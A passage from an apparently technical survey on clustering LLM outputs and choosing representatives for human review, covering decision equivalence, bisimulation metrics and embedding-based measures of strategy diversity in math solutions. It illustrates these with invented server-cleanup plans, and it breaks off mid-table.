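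The average similarity to the other seven plans is 0.900 for a checked plan, 0.893 for an unchecked one and 0.729 for the deletion plan, so a checked plan represents the cluster because it has the highest average. If one of the five checked plans had omitted the check, the first two averages would swap and an unchecked plan would represent the cluster, even though checked plans would still outnumber unchecked ones by four to three. This is because unchecked plans lie between the other two kinds, closer to bare deletion than checked plans are.

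Azizi instead uses the response that appears most often in a cluster. This works well for answers as short as "Paris", but eight long plans may all be worded differently. If only the two unchecked plans matched word for word, one of them would represent the cluster. Shorter plans have fewer words that can vary, so this rule may favour plans that leave out a step.

A reward model or an LLM judge can choose the highest-scoring member of a group, and a developer can instruct a judge to prefer plans with a tested backup. The result depends on whether the score accounts for the danger. If the score rewards simplicity, the model or judge could choose the plan that deletes the records without a copy.

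Each possible representative hides something different:

| Plan on the list | What the administrator does not see |
|---|---|
| Archive, check the copy, delete | Two plans rely on an untested copy, and one keeps no copy |
| Archive, delete | Five plans test the copy first, and one keeps no copy |
| Delete | Seven plans keep the records, five of them with a tested copy |

The hidden plans do no harm if the administrator carries out exactly the checked plan shown on the screen. But if the approval covers the whole cluster, another agent that picked a member at random would skip the test or the entire archive three times in eight. The administrator may also drop the check to save time, without knowing that it separates the plan on the screen from more dangerous ones in the cluster.

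### Displays that show more than the representatives

Software can also help a person read many outputs, rather than choosing a few for them to read. In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) built an interface that shows every response in full. It can highlight exact matches across responses or unusual words, and it can group sentences from different responses if they share words and appear at a similar point in the text. The user can see these groups as colours in a grid, or as a single list that puts each group's sentences together and shows repeated words in grey.

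For the eight plans in the merged cluster, the list might show eight sentences about deleting, seven about archiving and five about checking the copy. The administrator could tell from the smaller groups that some plans skip a step. The interface keeps a sentence that resembles no other as its own group, so a rare step stays visible.

Gero and colleagues tested the interface with 24 graduate students, who also used a plain interface that listed the responses. In one task, each student chose one of nine rewritten emails and edited it. The new interface made no significant difference to how long they took or how willing they were to send the result, and the students were divided over which interface they preferred. Nine emails were probably few enough to read without help.

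In the other task, the students had up to ten minutes to list differences between 25 responses from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They found significantly more differences with the new interface, but also spent longer, averaging 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8. Students who spent more time tended to find more differences, so the interface may have helped partly by keeping them engaged. The task also measured how well people notice differences between models, which is not quite the same as choosing the best option.

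Eight case studies, in which people brought their own work, give some idea of what a short list might hide. A participant working on journalistic feedback noticed that her prompt failed once in 50 responses, which mattered because a wrong output would break the web application she was planning. If the true failure rate was 2 per cent, a sample of ten responses would have contained no failures 82 per cent of the time. Another participant, who was looking at trademark disputes, used the sentence groups to compare adjectives because one changed word could affect a ruling, but she did not want to look at more than 20 responses. The highlighting also worked poorly when responses varied so much that few sentences matched.

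Another kind of display shows the choices that lead to different answers. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents turn an open-ended question into a tree of decisions. For "Should we fear death?", the user might first choose whether to begin with what death takes away or with the experience of facing it. Each choice leads to more questions and eventually an answer. The user can work down the tree choice by choice, or start from an answer and trace the assumptions behind it.

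The first question in a tree for the full disk could be whether to keep the old records, and the next could be whether to test the copy before deleting the originals. The three kinds of plan in the merged cluster would then be on separate branches, and the administrator would see how they differ. This works only if the tree includes the right questions. Ye and colleagues therefore had a language model check each decision for missing plausible options and run five other checks on the tree. After they adjusted the checks with an expert in each domain, the results matched the experts' verdicts on 91 per cent of new test cases.

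Ye and colleagues tested the interface with 15 students, five in each of three domains. The philosophy students wrote an essay after using ChatGPT, then explored the tree and revised the essay. One reversed their answer, one restructured the argument, two changed a definition or conclusion, and one added open questions. Students in the second group each ranked four possible replies to a controversial or risky request and described how an AI assistant should respond. After exploring the tree, two changed their ideal reply, and the other three kept theirs but added reasons, considerations or an offer of help. One student traced a set of bad replies to a single doubtful assumption higher in the tree. In the third group, four of five poetry students said they learned something about poetry from the tree, and none said the same of ChatGPT.

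These results suggest that people can use decision points to find options and assumptions they had missed, but the study did not measure whether their choices improved. Every student used the tree second, so a second look at the same question may explain some of the changes. Several students found the number of possibilities overwhelming or distracting. The philosophy trees averaged 60 decisions and 140 answers, so a person would still need help deciding which branches to read.

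## When two options can count as one for a decision

The choice a person faces determines which branches of a decision tree they need to read separately, and showing them every branch does not identify those. They may be able to treat two plans with different steps as interchangeable, but still need to distinguish between plans that differ by one word.

Two options are decision-equivalent for a given person if swapping one for the other would change the expected value by at most a stated tolerance, under every goal and circumstance that the person considers possible. If V(x, g, s) is the expected value of option x under goal g and circumstance s, and t is the tolerance, then x and y are equivalent when

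|V(x, g, s) − V(y, g, s)| ≤ t for every possible g and s

A circumstance here is something the person may know or find out before choosing but that is not available to the software, such as whether there is money for a new disk. Whether a copy will later turn out to be damaged is a matter of chance, so it goes into the expected value.

The table gives invented values, from 0 to 100, for three of the server plans. The goal is the same throughout.

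| Circumstance | Probability | Checked archive | Add storage | Compress logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive space and money for a disk | 50% | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Money for a disk only | 30% | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The definition compares the two plans in each circumstance separately because averaging can hide a large difference between them. On average, adding storage is worth 51 and compressing the logs is worth 55, a difference within the tolerance of 10, but the plans differ by 60 when there is no money for a disk. An administrator who knows there is money for a disk can ignore the last row, so the two plans count as one for that person.

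Whether two options count as one also depends on the stakes. Suppose an unchecked copy fails one time in a thousand. If the records are worth $10,000, skipping the check costs $10 on average, and an administrator with a tolerance of $100 can treat the checked and unchecked archive plans as one. If the records are worth $10 million, skipping the check costs $10,000 on average, so the same two texts describe different options because the cost exceeds the administrator's tolerance.

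The question also determines which differences count. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) suggests that two answers to a question could count as equivalent if a language model gives them identical scores, although the paper uses a more general test of meaning. If the model scored the server plans, the two archive plans would probably tie on cost but should differ on safety.

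Unlike sameness of meaning, decision equivalence is transitive only when the tolerance is zero. With a tolerance of 10, a plan worth 60 is equivalent to plans worth 50 and 70, but those two differ by 20 and are not equivalent to each other. Clustering should therefore limit the spread of values within each cluster.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose the administrator knows which row of the table applies and picks the best plan on the short list for that row. The expected value of the list is

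value of list = Σₛ pₛ × (value of the best listed plan in circumstance s)

where pₛ is the probability of circumstance s. A list with all three plans is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 78.

If a false split fills two of the three places with different wordings of the checked archive, and added storage takes the third, the list is worth 66. A false merge can also reduce the list's value to 66. This happens if the software puts added storage and log compression in one cluster and shows only added storage, assuming that a useless plan fills the free place.

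The false split is easier to fix than the false merge. Adding a fourth place to the list would bring log compression back after the false split. Extra places don't help after the false merge, because the software treats log compression as already represented. A false split also does little harm when no useful options remain, since the reader only loses the time spent reading a repeat.

A false merge can be far more expensive if approving the representative approves its whole cluster. The earlier merged cluster contained five checked archive plans, two unchecked ones and one bare deletion. If losing the records would cost $1 million, each unchecked plan has an expected loss of $1,000 and the bare deletion has a loss of $1 million. An agent that picked a plan at random from the cluster would lose $125,250 on average, almost all of it from the bare deletion.

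One precaution is to judge a cluster by its worst member. *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) does something similar when training language models. It groups sampled responses with k-means and uses the lowest-rated response in each cluster as an example of what the model should avoid. If a person approved the lowest-rated plan in a cluster, the others would be rated at least as high, but that is reassuring only if the rating reflects how dangerous the plans are.

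The formula for the value of a list has a precedent in data mining. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (1998), in *A Microeconomic View of Data Mining*, proposed evaluating operations such as clustering by their usefulness in making decisions. In a companion paper, *Segmentation Problems*, they consider a company that chooses k decisions, x₁ to xₖ, and serves each customer with whichever is best for that customer. The company maximises

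Σᵢ max( fᵢ(x₁), …, fᵢ(xₖ) )

where fᵢ(x) is the value of decision x for customer i. For example, a mail-order firm might have 60 customers who like the same two gardening tools and 40 who like the same two books. If it can print only one catalogue with two items, it should list the tools, which gives 120 matches between customers and items they like. With two such catalogues it gets 200. Customers who do best with the same catalogue form a cluster, however much they differ in other ways.

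The short list has the same structure, with circumstances in place of customers and plans in place of catalogues. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe a version that subtracts a penalty for each extra decision, much as each extra plan takes the reader's time. If the penalty is 5 points per plan, the best single plan in the table is log compression, with a net value of 50. The best pair, the checked archive and log compression, has a net value of 65, and all three plans together have 63. Added storage should therefore be left off the list, even though it is the best plan 30 per cent of the time.

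Finding the best decisions can be computationally hard. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that choosing one catalogue is trivial but choosing two is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. For a short list, software can simply try every combination, such as all 220 ways to pick three plans from twelve. The greater difficulty is that the software doesn't have the values in the table. Embedding distance is attractive because it needs only the text.

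### The argument for relying on small distances

The case for using embedding clusters in place of known values has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Texts with close embeddings have close values. For some constant L, |U(x) − U(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y), where U is value and d is embedding distance.
2. Clusters are tight, so every member lies within a distance ε of the representative.
3. The representative is therefore worth at most L × ε less than the best plan it hides.

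The conclusion follows from the premises. The inequality in the first premise is a Lipschitz condition, in which L limits how fast value can change with distance.

Software can keep clusters tight, but common grouping rules do not always do so. Connected components allow chaining. Greedy seeding limits only each plan's distance from the seed, so the bound holds only if the seed is the representative. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, prevent chaining by running DBSCAN repeatedly, shrinking the linking distance by 5 per cent each time until every pair in every cluster is within the chosen limit.

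Showing that close texts have close values is much harder. Suppose the plans "Copy the records, then delete the originals" and "Delete the originals, then copy the records" have a cosine similarity of 0.96. The first is worth 100, and the second is worth 0 because nothing remains to copy. Their distance is 0.04, so L must be at least 100/0.04 = 2,500. If the software merges plans up to a distance of 0.20, the bound on the loss is at least 2,500 × 0.20 = 500. This is useless because it is five times the difference in value between the two plans.

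A stricter threshold could guarantee a loss of at most 10, but it would probably separate most paraphrases, because the software could merge only plans within a distance of 0.004 (a similarity of at least 0.996). The pair is invented, but one real pair like it would cause the same problem, because L has to cover every pair. Testing more pairs can show that L is too small but can't prove that it is large enough.

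Ye and Yoganarasimhan provide the best evidence for the premise. They estimate how much each customer review contributes to a language model's summary, so that a platform could pay its sources fairly. An exact calculation requires a separate summary for every combination of reviews, so they cluster reviews with similar embeddings and divide each cluster's value equally among its members.

An experiment tested whether similar reviews make similar contributions to a summary, using 48 queries about Amazon products with eight reviews each. For every pair of reviews, it compared how much each would add to the summary's score, from 0 to 10, when added to each possible subset of the other six. For pairs within a distance of 0.4, the two contributions differed by no more than 2.5 times the distance in more than 95 per cent of comparisons. The contributions of two reviews 0.20 apart would therefore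 usually differ by at most half a point.

This evidence supports clustering reviews, but it applies only partly to plans. Many of the comparisons add a review to several others, and at that point almost any single review may change the summary very little. Ye and Yoganarasimhan attribute the exceptions to randomness in the language model's scoring. A payment scheme can still work with a few exceptions, but in a short list of plans, an exception may be the plan that loses the records.

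Their general error bound does not need the Lipschitz condition, because it uses the actual spread of values inside each cluster. Software could likewise have a person or an LLM judge score several members of each cluster, including those furthest from the representative. If the scores vary widely, the cluster needs splitting, whatever the distances are.

*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) assumes a similar smoothness condition for a reward based on the probabilities that a model assigns to text, and supports it by slightly altering the embeddings of 100 prompts. The paper notes that the condition may fail for arbitrary or discontinuous rewards. A plan's value can change this abruptly when the order of two steps determines whether the records survive.

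*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) analyses the error that results when an embedding treats different responses as the same. This error is of order ε²ᵅ, where ε bounds the distance between merged responses and α measures how smoothly their value changes. Ignoring constants, if ε is 0.1, the error is 0.01 for α = 1 (the Lipschitz case) and 0.1 for α = 0.5.

### Distances built from consequences

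When the consequences of actions are known, one can construct a distance for which the first premise is a theorem. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) does this for Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions over time. The model has a set of states and a set of actions. Each action in each state gives a reward and leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

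Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. This is an exact form of equivalence by consequences, and Ferns and colleagues consider it too strict, because a tiny change in one probability can break it. They replace it with a distance:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ c₁ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c₂ K(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ]

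The first term compares the immediate rewards r for action a, and the second compares the probabilities P of the states that may follow. The weights c₁ and c₂ set the importance of each term, and a natural choice is c₁ = 1 − γ and c₂ = γ. The formula uses the action for which the two states differ most.

K is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest total movement of probability needed to turn one set of next-state probabilities into the other. Moving an amount m from state u to state v adds m × d(u, v) to the total. Two states are therefore close if they lead to states that are themselves close. Because d appears on both sides of the formula, the algorithm starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the distances settle.

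As an example, let γ be 0.9 and suppose the server's records end up either safe, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, or lost, which gives 0. The distance between these two outcomes is 1. A server with a checked copy always keeps its records, while one with an unchecked copy loses them one time in a thousand. If the immediate rewards are equal, the distance between the two servers is 0.9 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.0009, however the plans that led to them were worded. If the unchecked copy failed half the time, the distance would be 0.45.

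Ferns and colleagues proved that the best achievable values of two states differ by at most d/c₁, provided that c₂ is at least γ. In the example the limit is 0.0009/0.1 = 0.009, which is exactly the true difference, on a scale that goes up to 10. Clusters get a guarantee too. If the software groups states within ε of a seed, the value of each cluster differs from that of any member by at most

2ε / (c₁(1 − γ))

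With γ = 0.9 this is 200ε, so even here the guarantee is uninformative once ε reaches 0.05. When Ferns and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid, the bounds became looser as γ rose.

Computing these distances requires a full list of states, rewards and probabilities. A plan in ordinary prose does not supply these, so methods that compare written plans by their consequences have to estimate them. The reward function also represents a single goal, whereas the reader's goal may be unknown. Ferns and colleagues extended the approach to infinitely many states in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, and *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) covers the case without discounting, but both papers take the states, rewards and probabilities as given.

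### Testing whether a distance measures value

A developer with no model of the consequences can still test what embedding distance measures. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that researchers too often skip this test and name cosine distance after what they want to measure, such as novelty or creativity.

They explain the problem by supposing that an embedding has two parts, c for the property of interest and z for everything else, such as topic and style. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is then

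(c₁·c₂ + z₁·z₂) / (√(|c₁|² + |z₁|²) × √(|c₂|² + |z₂|²))

where the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Suppose z is seven times as long as c. Two plans with identical z and exactly opposite c have a similarity of (49 − 1)/50 = 0.96, the same as the invented pair of copying plans. Two plans with identical c, whose z parts have a similarity of 0.9, score only 0.90. The plans that differ in the property of interest come out as more alike.

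Li, Yu and colleagues adapt methods that psychologists have long used to test questionnaires for this kind of fault. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with an independent measure of the same thing. For server plans, administrators could rate how much it would matter if they got one plan instead of another, and the developer could check whether embedding distance rises with the ratings. Discriminant validity means that the measure does not merely track something else, such as topic or length. In a related test, the developer checks whether the measure improves predictions after accounting for those other features.

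Li, Yu and colleagues applied two of their checks to a score that uses sentence embeddings to estimate whether a comment expresses gratitude. The score was fairly stable when they changed the encoder, the pooling method and the punctuation. Topic features alone explained 78 per cent of the score's variation, which the researchers treat as a warning sign. Adding the score to features for topic, length and style still raised the AUROC for human gratitude labels from 0.966 to 0.983.

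The warning is less clear than it looks, because the topic features came from the words in the comments. Such features can pick up the word "thanks", which is also the most obvious sign of gratitude. The same difficulty would arise with plans, where the word "check" is a feature of the wording but may also name the step that makes a plan safe. A developer has to decide which features are irrelevant before testing whether a distance depends on them.

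Few researchers run such tests thoroughly. Li, Yu and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that propose ways to measure social concepts in text. One paper fully demonstrated convergent validity, and 12 offered partial evidence of it. None fully demonstrated discriminant validity, though 11 offered partial evidence. The sample is small and the categories are coarse.

Qiu and colleagues offer a practical model for collecting the ratings. Their annotators first rated how similar pairs of responses were overall, then rated the same pairs separately for meaning and form. The researchers also rewrote some responses to change the form but keep the content, then compared each kind of rating with embedding similarity and other measures. A study of plans could also ask annotators to rate how much the difference between two plans would matter to the decision.

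### A rough filter without a guarantee

The best reply to these objections is that a filter can be useful without a guarantee. Without grouping, the administrator might read three of the twelve server plans at random. If both kinds of archive plan have the values in the archive column and bare deletion is worth 0, three random plans have an expected value of about 63. The list that wrongly merged log compression with added storage was worth 66, slightly more than a random selection. Correct clusters would have given 78.

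Embedding distance carries some information about what people value. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) studied platforms where people write opinions and vote on others' statements. They sorted the statements by embedding similarity to each participant's own text. Approval was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar fifth than in the least similar fifth with all four encoders they tried.

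However, much of that signal may come from people with the same opinion using similar words. To separate opinion from wording, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite participants' opinions in two ways, once keeping the opinion but changing the wording, and once reversing the opinion but keeping most of the wording. The encoders placed the version with the same opinion closer to the original only 6 to 48 per cent of the time, although they correctly predicted which of two ordinary statements a participant preferred 58 to 65 per cent of the time.

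The embeddings still contained much of the missing information. Blair and colleagues left the best encoder unchanged and used participants' votes to learn which combinations of the numbers in its embeddings mattered on each topic. Distances based on these combinations were right 78 per cent of the time on ordinary statements and 81 per cent on the rewritten ones. About 50 labelled comparisons per topic were enough to outperform an encoder they had retrained on artificial examples. Unlike Tacheny's calibration, this method can change which pairs rank as closest, so it might help with plans if people first rated some of them, but Blair and colleagues tested it only on opinions.

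Whether a rough filter is good enough depends on what happens after a mistake. A wrong merge may only waste some time if the person can open each cluster and ask for more plans. But if one click approves everything in the cluster, the person can still authorise the plan that deletes the records, even when the filter is right on average. Blair and colleagues advise against basing binding decisions even on their improved embeddings.

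## Does embedding distance track differences of approach?

Correct solutions to a mathematics problem reach the same answer, so a test of functional equivalence that compares only answers would put them in one cluster. They can still differ in approach, meaning the underlying method apart from wording and layout. People can judge the approach separately, so mathematics is a good place to test whether embedding distance measures anything beyond wording.

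### What counts as a different approach

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, say that two correct solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), in how they set up the problem (such as defining a new function or substituting directly), or in their viewpoint (such as using coordinates or reasoning from the shapes themselves).

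To test whether people could apply this definition, Lee and colleagues collected 80 pairs of solutions from 20 problems. They labelled half the pairs as using the same approach and half as using different approaches. Two of 17 annotators, all with degrees in engineering-related fields, judged each pair. The two annotators agreed on 80 per cent of pairs, and Lee and colleagues settled the rest. Agreement was 91 per cent on algebra problems but only 67 per cent on geometry and on counting and probability. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the boundary between approaches is unclear in some subjects.

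An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, matched the final labels on 85 per cent of pairs. It matched 62 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed, but only six of the 16 disputed pairs. The judge is reliable on clear cases, while the disputed ones may not have a single right answer. With early versions of the prompt, the judge split solutions over notation and layout, so the final version includes an instruction to merge when in doubt. That instruction suits a count of approaches, but it would make false merges more likely on a short list.

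Many problems don't allow several approaches. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 propose four approaches to each problem, and kept the problem if a small model, Qwen3-4B, could reach the right answer with at least three distinct ones. About a third of problems from the MATH competition collection passed, as did nearly half of a harder olympiad collection, but only nine of 1,319 grade-school problems did. The filter also removed problems with very short solutions, which may explain part of the gap. Still, Troshin and colleagues found more varied arithmetic steps on grade-school problems, and much of that variety may have been within one approach.

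### What extra approaches are worth

A set of candidate solutions is more useful when it includes more approaches. Lee and colleagues had three models write solutions to 469 of the selected problems, each following a given approach. They then built sets of equal size that used one, two or four approaches, with the same average accuracy per solution. The table shows pass@16, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 solutions is correct, first for one approach and then for four.

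| Model | Voting | Best-of-n | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1 → 64.9 | 67.0 → 72.7 | 81.7 → 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0 → 57.4 | 46.5 → 54.9 | 69.3 → 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 → 71.6 | 72.6 → 78.8 | 83.9 → 89.2 |

With GPT-4o-mini, four solutions that each used a different approach included a correct one 79.7 per cent of the time, about as often as eight solutions that all used the same approach (79.5 per cent). This is likely because solutions with the same approach tend to go wrong in the same place.

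The approaches in this experiment came from GPT-5.2. The gains were smaller when GPT-4o-mini proposed its own approaches. Voting over 16 solutions rose from 67.4 to 69.8 per cent, and best-of-n from 74.6 to 75.8 per cent, which could be due to chance.

An approach also helps only if the model can carry it out. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions with different approaches, and another to write three differently formatted solutions with the same approach. The first copy was 11.7 percentage points more accurate on problems where the model could carry out the alternative approaches. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could carry them out, the advantage was 3.5 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

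### Shared setup text and paraphrase

If embedding distance tracked approach, software could easily find these useful sets. Lee and colleagues compared the human labels with cosine distance and with bigram distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of the two solutions' neighbouring word pairs. Both measures sometimes placed solutions with the same approach far apart and solutions with different approaches close together. In one example, two solutions use the discriminant of a quadratic but differ in their algebra, while a third uses another method with notation much like the second's. Both measures place the second solution closer to the third than to the first.

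One cause is shared setup text. Whatever their approach, most correct solutions restate the conditions, begin with the same steps and format the answer alike. To estimate how much text is shared, Lee and colleagues took each word in a solution and calculated the percentage of correct solutions to the same problem that contained it. The average was 61.2 per cent for the median problem. On problems with a higher average than that, both measures were much worse at separating same-approach pairs from different-approach pairs.

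Paraphrase causes the opposite mistake. Lee and colleagues rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. These local changes alone pushed same-approach pairs further apart than the original different-approach pairs. Changing the overall presentation as well, such as from compact to wordy, made little further difference.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose each solution has 100 distinct word pairs, 60 of them in the setup. Two solutions with identical setups and methods that have no word pairs in common share 60 of 140 distinct pairs, so their bigram distance is 0.57. Two solutions with the same method but different wording might share only 30 pairs from the setup and 20 from the method, or 50 of 150, which gives a distance of 0.67. The paraphrase therefore counts as more different than the solution with a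 different method.

### Comparing steps instead of whole texts

Summarising each solution before embedding it should remove some of this noise. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, have a language model reduce each solution to three to five short descriptions of its steps, leaving out the particular numbers. Their software embeds each step and matches every step in the shorter list to the closest step in the longer one. The score is the average distance of these matches:

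D(A, B) = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ [1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)]

Here aᵢ is the embedding of step i in the shorter list, which has m steps, and bⱼ is the embedding of step j in the longer list.

The distance between a solution and a longer version of it is low, as intended, because every step of the shorter one has a close match in the longer one. This is a serious drawback for plans. The distance between the server plans "archive, delete" and "archive, check the copy, delete" would be close to zero, even though only the second includes the check. The formula also ignores the order of the steps, which can matter as much as a missing step.

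Ju and colleagues tested the measure on 100 problems, each with at least ten long solutions. Each method picked the two solutions it rated most different, and an LLM judged whether they used different strategies.

| Method of choosing the pair | Pairs with different strategies |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 27% |
| Embeddings of full texts | 40% |
| Language model reading all the summaries | 44% |
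| Embeddings of whole summaries | 48% |
| Reasoning Path Divergence | 53% |

Summarising seems to account for more of the improvement than matching individual steps does. The last two rows differ by only five problems, which could easily be due to chance.

The success rates also depend on how strict the judge is. In a separate check of the whole collection, a language model found that for 58 per cent of problems, all the solutions followed essentially one strategy. If that were right, no method could succeed on much more than 42 per cent of problems, so the judge in the main test probably had a looser standard for calling two strategies different.

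### Adding one more approach

In a larger test, Lee and colleagues compared Reasoning Path Divergence with cosine distance, bigram distance, Self-BLEU (which measures overlapping phrases), and the number of distinct equations divided by the total number of equations in the set. Each comparison used two sets of four solutions to the same problem, and one set contained one more approach than the other, according to the LLM judge. A measure's concordance is the fraction of comparisons in which it gave the set with more approaches a higher diversity score. Guessing gives 0.5.

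The measures did well on comparisons of one approach with two, but their concordance fell substantially for two against three and for three against four. The pattern held for solutions from three models, and cosine distance showed the same weakness with four other encoders, two of them designed for code. Results on Olympiad problems were similar.

Part of the fall is arithmetic. Four solutions form six pairs. If the solutions are spread as evenly as possible across approaches, the number of pairs that share an approach is six with one approach, two with two, one with three, and zero with four. Going from one approach to two therefore changes four pairs, while each later step changes only one. For a measure that averages pairwise distances, the difference to detect is four times as large at that first step, even if the measure judges every pair equally well.

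The measures were not especially good at judging single pairs either. Cosine distance was weaker than both bigram distance and Reasoning Path Divergence on all three models' solutions, and Reasoning Path Divergence did no better overall than bigram distance. These findings are compatible with the result from Ju and colleagues, who looked only for the most different pair among many solutions, because a measure can find extreme cases and still rank ordinary pairs badly.

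For a short list, the harder comparisons matter most. If the list already has two approaches and one place left, the software must identify which remaining candidate adds a third, and embedding distance is least reliable for this task.

### A threshold that people helped to set

Embeddings did much better in a different test. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a training method called VEPO led a model to use more strategies. They define a strategy as a shared mathematical plan, invariant, decomposition or substitution, regardless of wording or notation. They removed the final answers, embedded the remaining reasoning with gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct and grouped it by average linkage.

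They used human-labelled pairs to choose one distance threshold for all problems. Two annotators, who were not shown which training method had produced each solution, labelled 600 pairs with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On separate labelled pairs, the software had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. If these figures refer to same-strategy pairs, as is usual for clustering, 12 per cent of the pairs it joined used different strategies, and it split 16 per cent of the pairs that used the same strategy.

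These figures alone do not give the rate at which the software merges two different strategies, because that also depends on what share of the labelled pairs had different strategies. If half did, the software merged about 11 per cent of those pairs. If a quarter did, it merged about 34 per cent. For a short list, this rate matters more than precision, because each such mistake could hide an option.

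Calibration alone can't explain why Fu and colleagues' results look better than those of Lee and colleagues, because a threshold doesn't change which pairs an encoder ranks as closest. Removing the answers takes out some shared text, but the choice of problems may matter more. Lee and colleagues kept only problems with several workable approaches and compared solutions to the same problem. Fu and colleagues used one threshold across ordinary problems, and the solutions to some of these may all be nearly alike. A method can score well on such a mixture partly by recognising which problems have little variety in their solutions, even if it is worse at separating approaches within a varied problem.

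### Comparing methods instead of candidates

Fu and colleagues also required less of their embeddings than making a short list does. They took eight correct solutions per problem from a model trained with VEPO and eight from one trained with GRPO, a standard method. Over 441 problems, the VEPO solutions formed an average of 2.68 clusters per problem and the GRPO solutions 2.31.

Averaging over many problems can reveal such a difference even when the comparison on each problem is unreliable. Suppose the true difference is 0.37 clusters, but random clustering errors add noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each comparison. A single problem would then favour the right method only about 57 per cent of the time. Averaging over 441 problems reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 2/√441, or about 0.1, so the difference is easy to detect. A person with one problem and one short list doesn't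 benefit from this averaging.

Averaging removes only errors that are as likely to favour one method as the other. VEPO rewards correct solutions to which the model currently assigns low probability, and unusual wording also lowers a solution's probability. Some of the extra clusters could therefore differ only in wording.

Product ideas show an error that averaging does not remove. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared fitness product ideas from 99 people with ideas from 99 separate GPT-4o sessions. Two people both suggested eating more fruit but used different words, and their ideas had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. Two of the model's ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. People vary their wording more than the model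 does, so embeddings exaggerate how much more diverse people's ideas are.

Deng and colleagues therefore used categories as their main measure and embeddings as a check. A language model labelled each idea by fitness goal (nine categories), psychological need (nine) and product form (ten). The 990 ideas from people covered 208 combinations of categories, compared with 89 for the model's ideas. Embeddings ranked the experimental conditions in the same order, but the standardised gap between people and the model was two to three times as large when measured with embeddings.

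Categories also have limits. Two language models gave the same label 76.9 per cent of the time, and the labels don't capture differences outside the three chosen features.

Different measures can also rank the same method above another yet differ on which method is best. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes SEPO, which searches for ten system prompts (standing instructions to a model) that lead to different kinds of response, then uses one at random each time. In tests on three models and four collections of tasks, SEPO had higher embedding diversity than ordinary sampling in all 12 combinations of model and collection, and a higher diversity score from an LLM judge in 11.

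Embedding distance and the judge's score agreed much less on which of six methods gave the most diverse responses. SEPO came first in six combinations by each measure, but only three of these were the same, the overlap expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The comparison is rough, partly because the judge scored responses at only one temperature. The judge's score is also an uncertain standard, because when Chen and colleagues had five language models score the same responses, the models agreed less on diversity than on quality or novelty.

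SEPO selects prompts by how much they change the probabilities that the model assigns to its responses. When the researchers instead selected prompts by the cosine similarity between them, diversity and novelty fell substantially. Two prompts can be worded very differently and still produce much the same responses.

### Rewarding variety in training

A measure becomes less trustworthy when a model is trained to raise it. Lee and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They used GPT-5.2 to count the approaches among correct solutions and estimated the average number in a sample of 16. This average depends on both how many approaches the model has and how evenly it uses them. For example, if 64 correct solutions were split among three approaches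 in groups of 60, three and one, a random sample of 16 would contain 1.83 approaches on average.

Before training, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 2.30 approaches. After training with GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers, it averaged 1.71 over three runs. Adding a reward for distance between embeddings gave 1.69, a reward for differences in wording gave 1.61, and a reward for distinct equations gave 1.75. None of these three averages differs from 1.71 by more than the variation between runs.

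The reward for wording did make the solutions look more varied. Lee and colleagues found that 80.6 per cent of the increase over the later part of training came from larger differences between solutions with the same approach. The wording measure showed rising variety while the number of approaches was lower than at the start.

Lee and colleagues tried rewarding differences of approach directly by putting an LLM judge into the training process. GPT-5.2 would have been expensive, so they used an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The judge clustered the correct solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a bonus that shrank as its cluster grew. With a bonus of 1/√n for a cluster of size n, eight solutions earn 2.83 in total if they are all in one cluster and 5.66 if they are split evenly among four.

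The table shows the average number of approaches each judge counted after single training runs. The smoothed bonus shrinks more slowly as clusters grow.

| Training | Counted by GPT-5.2 | Counted by the Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 2.031 |
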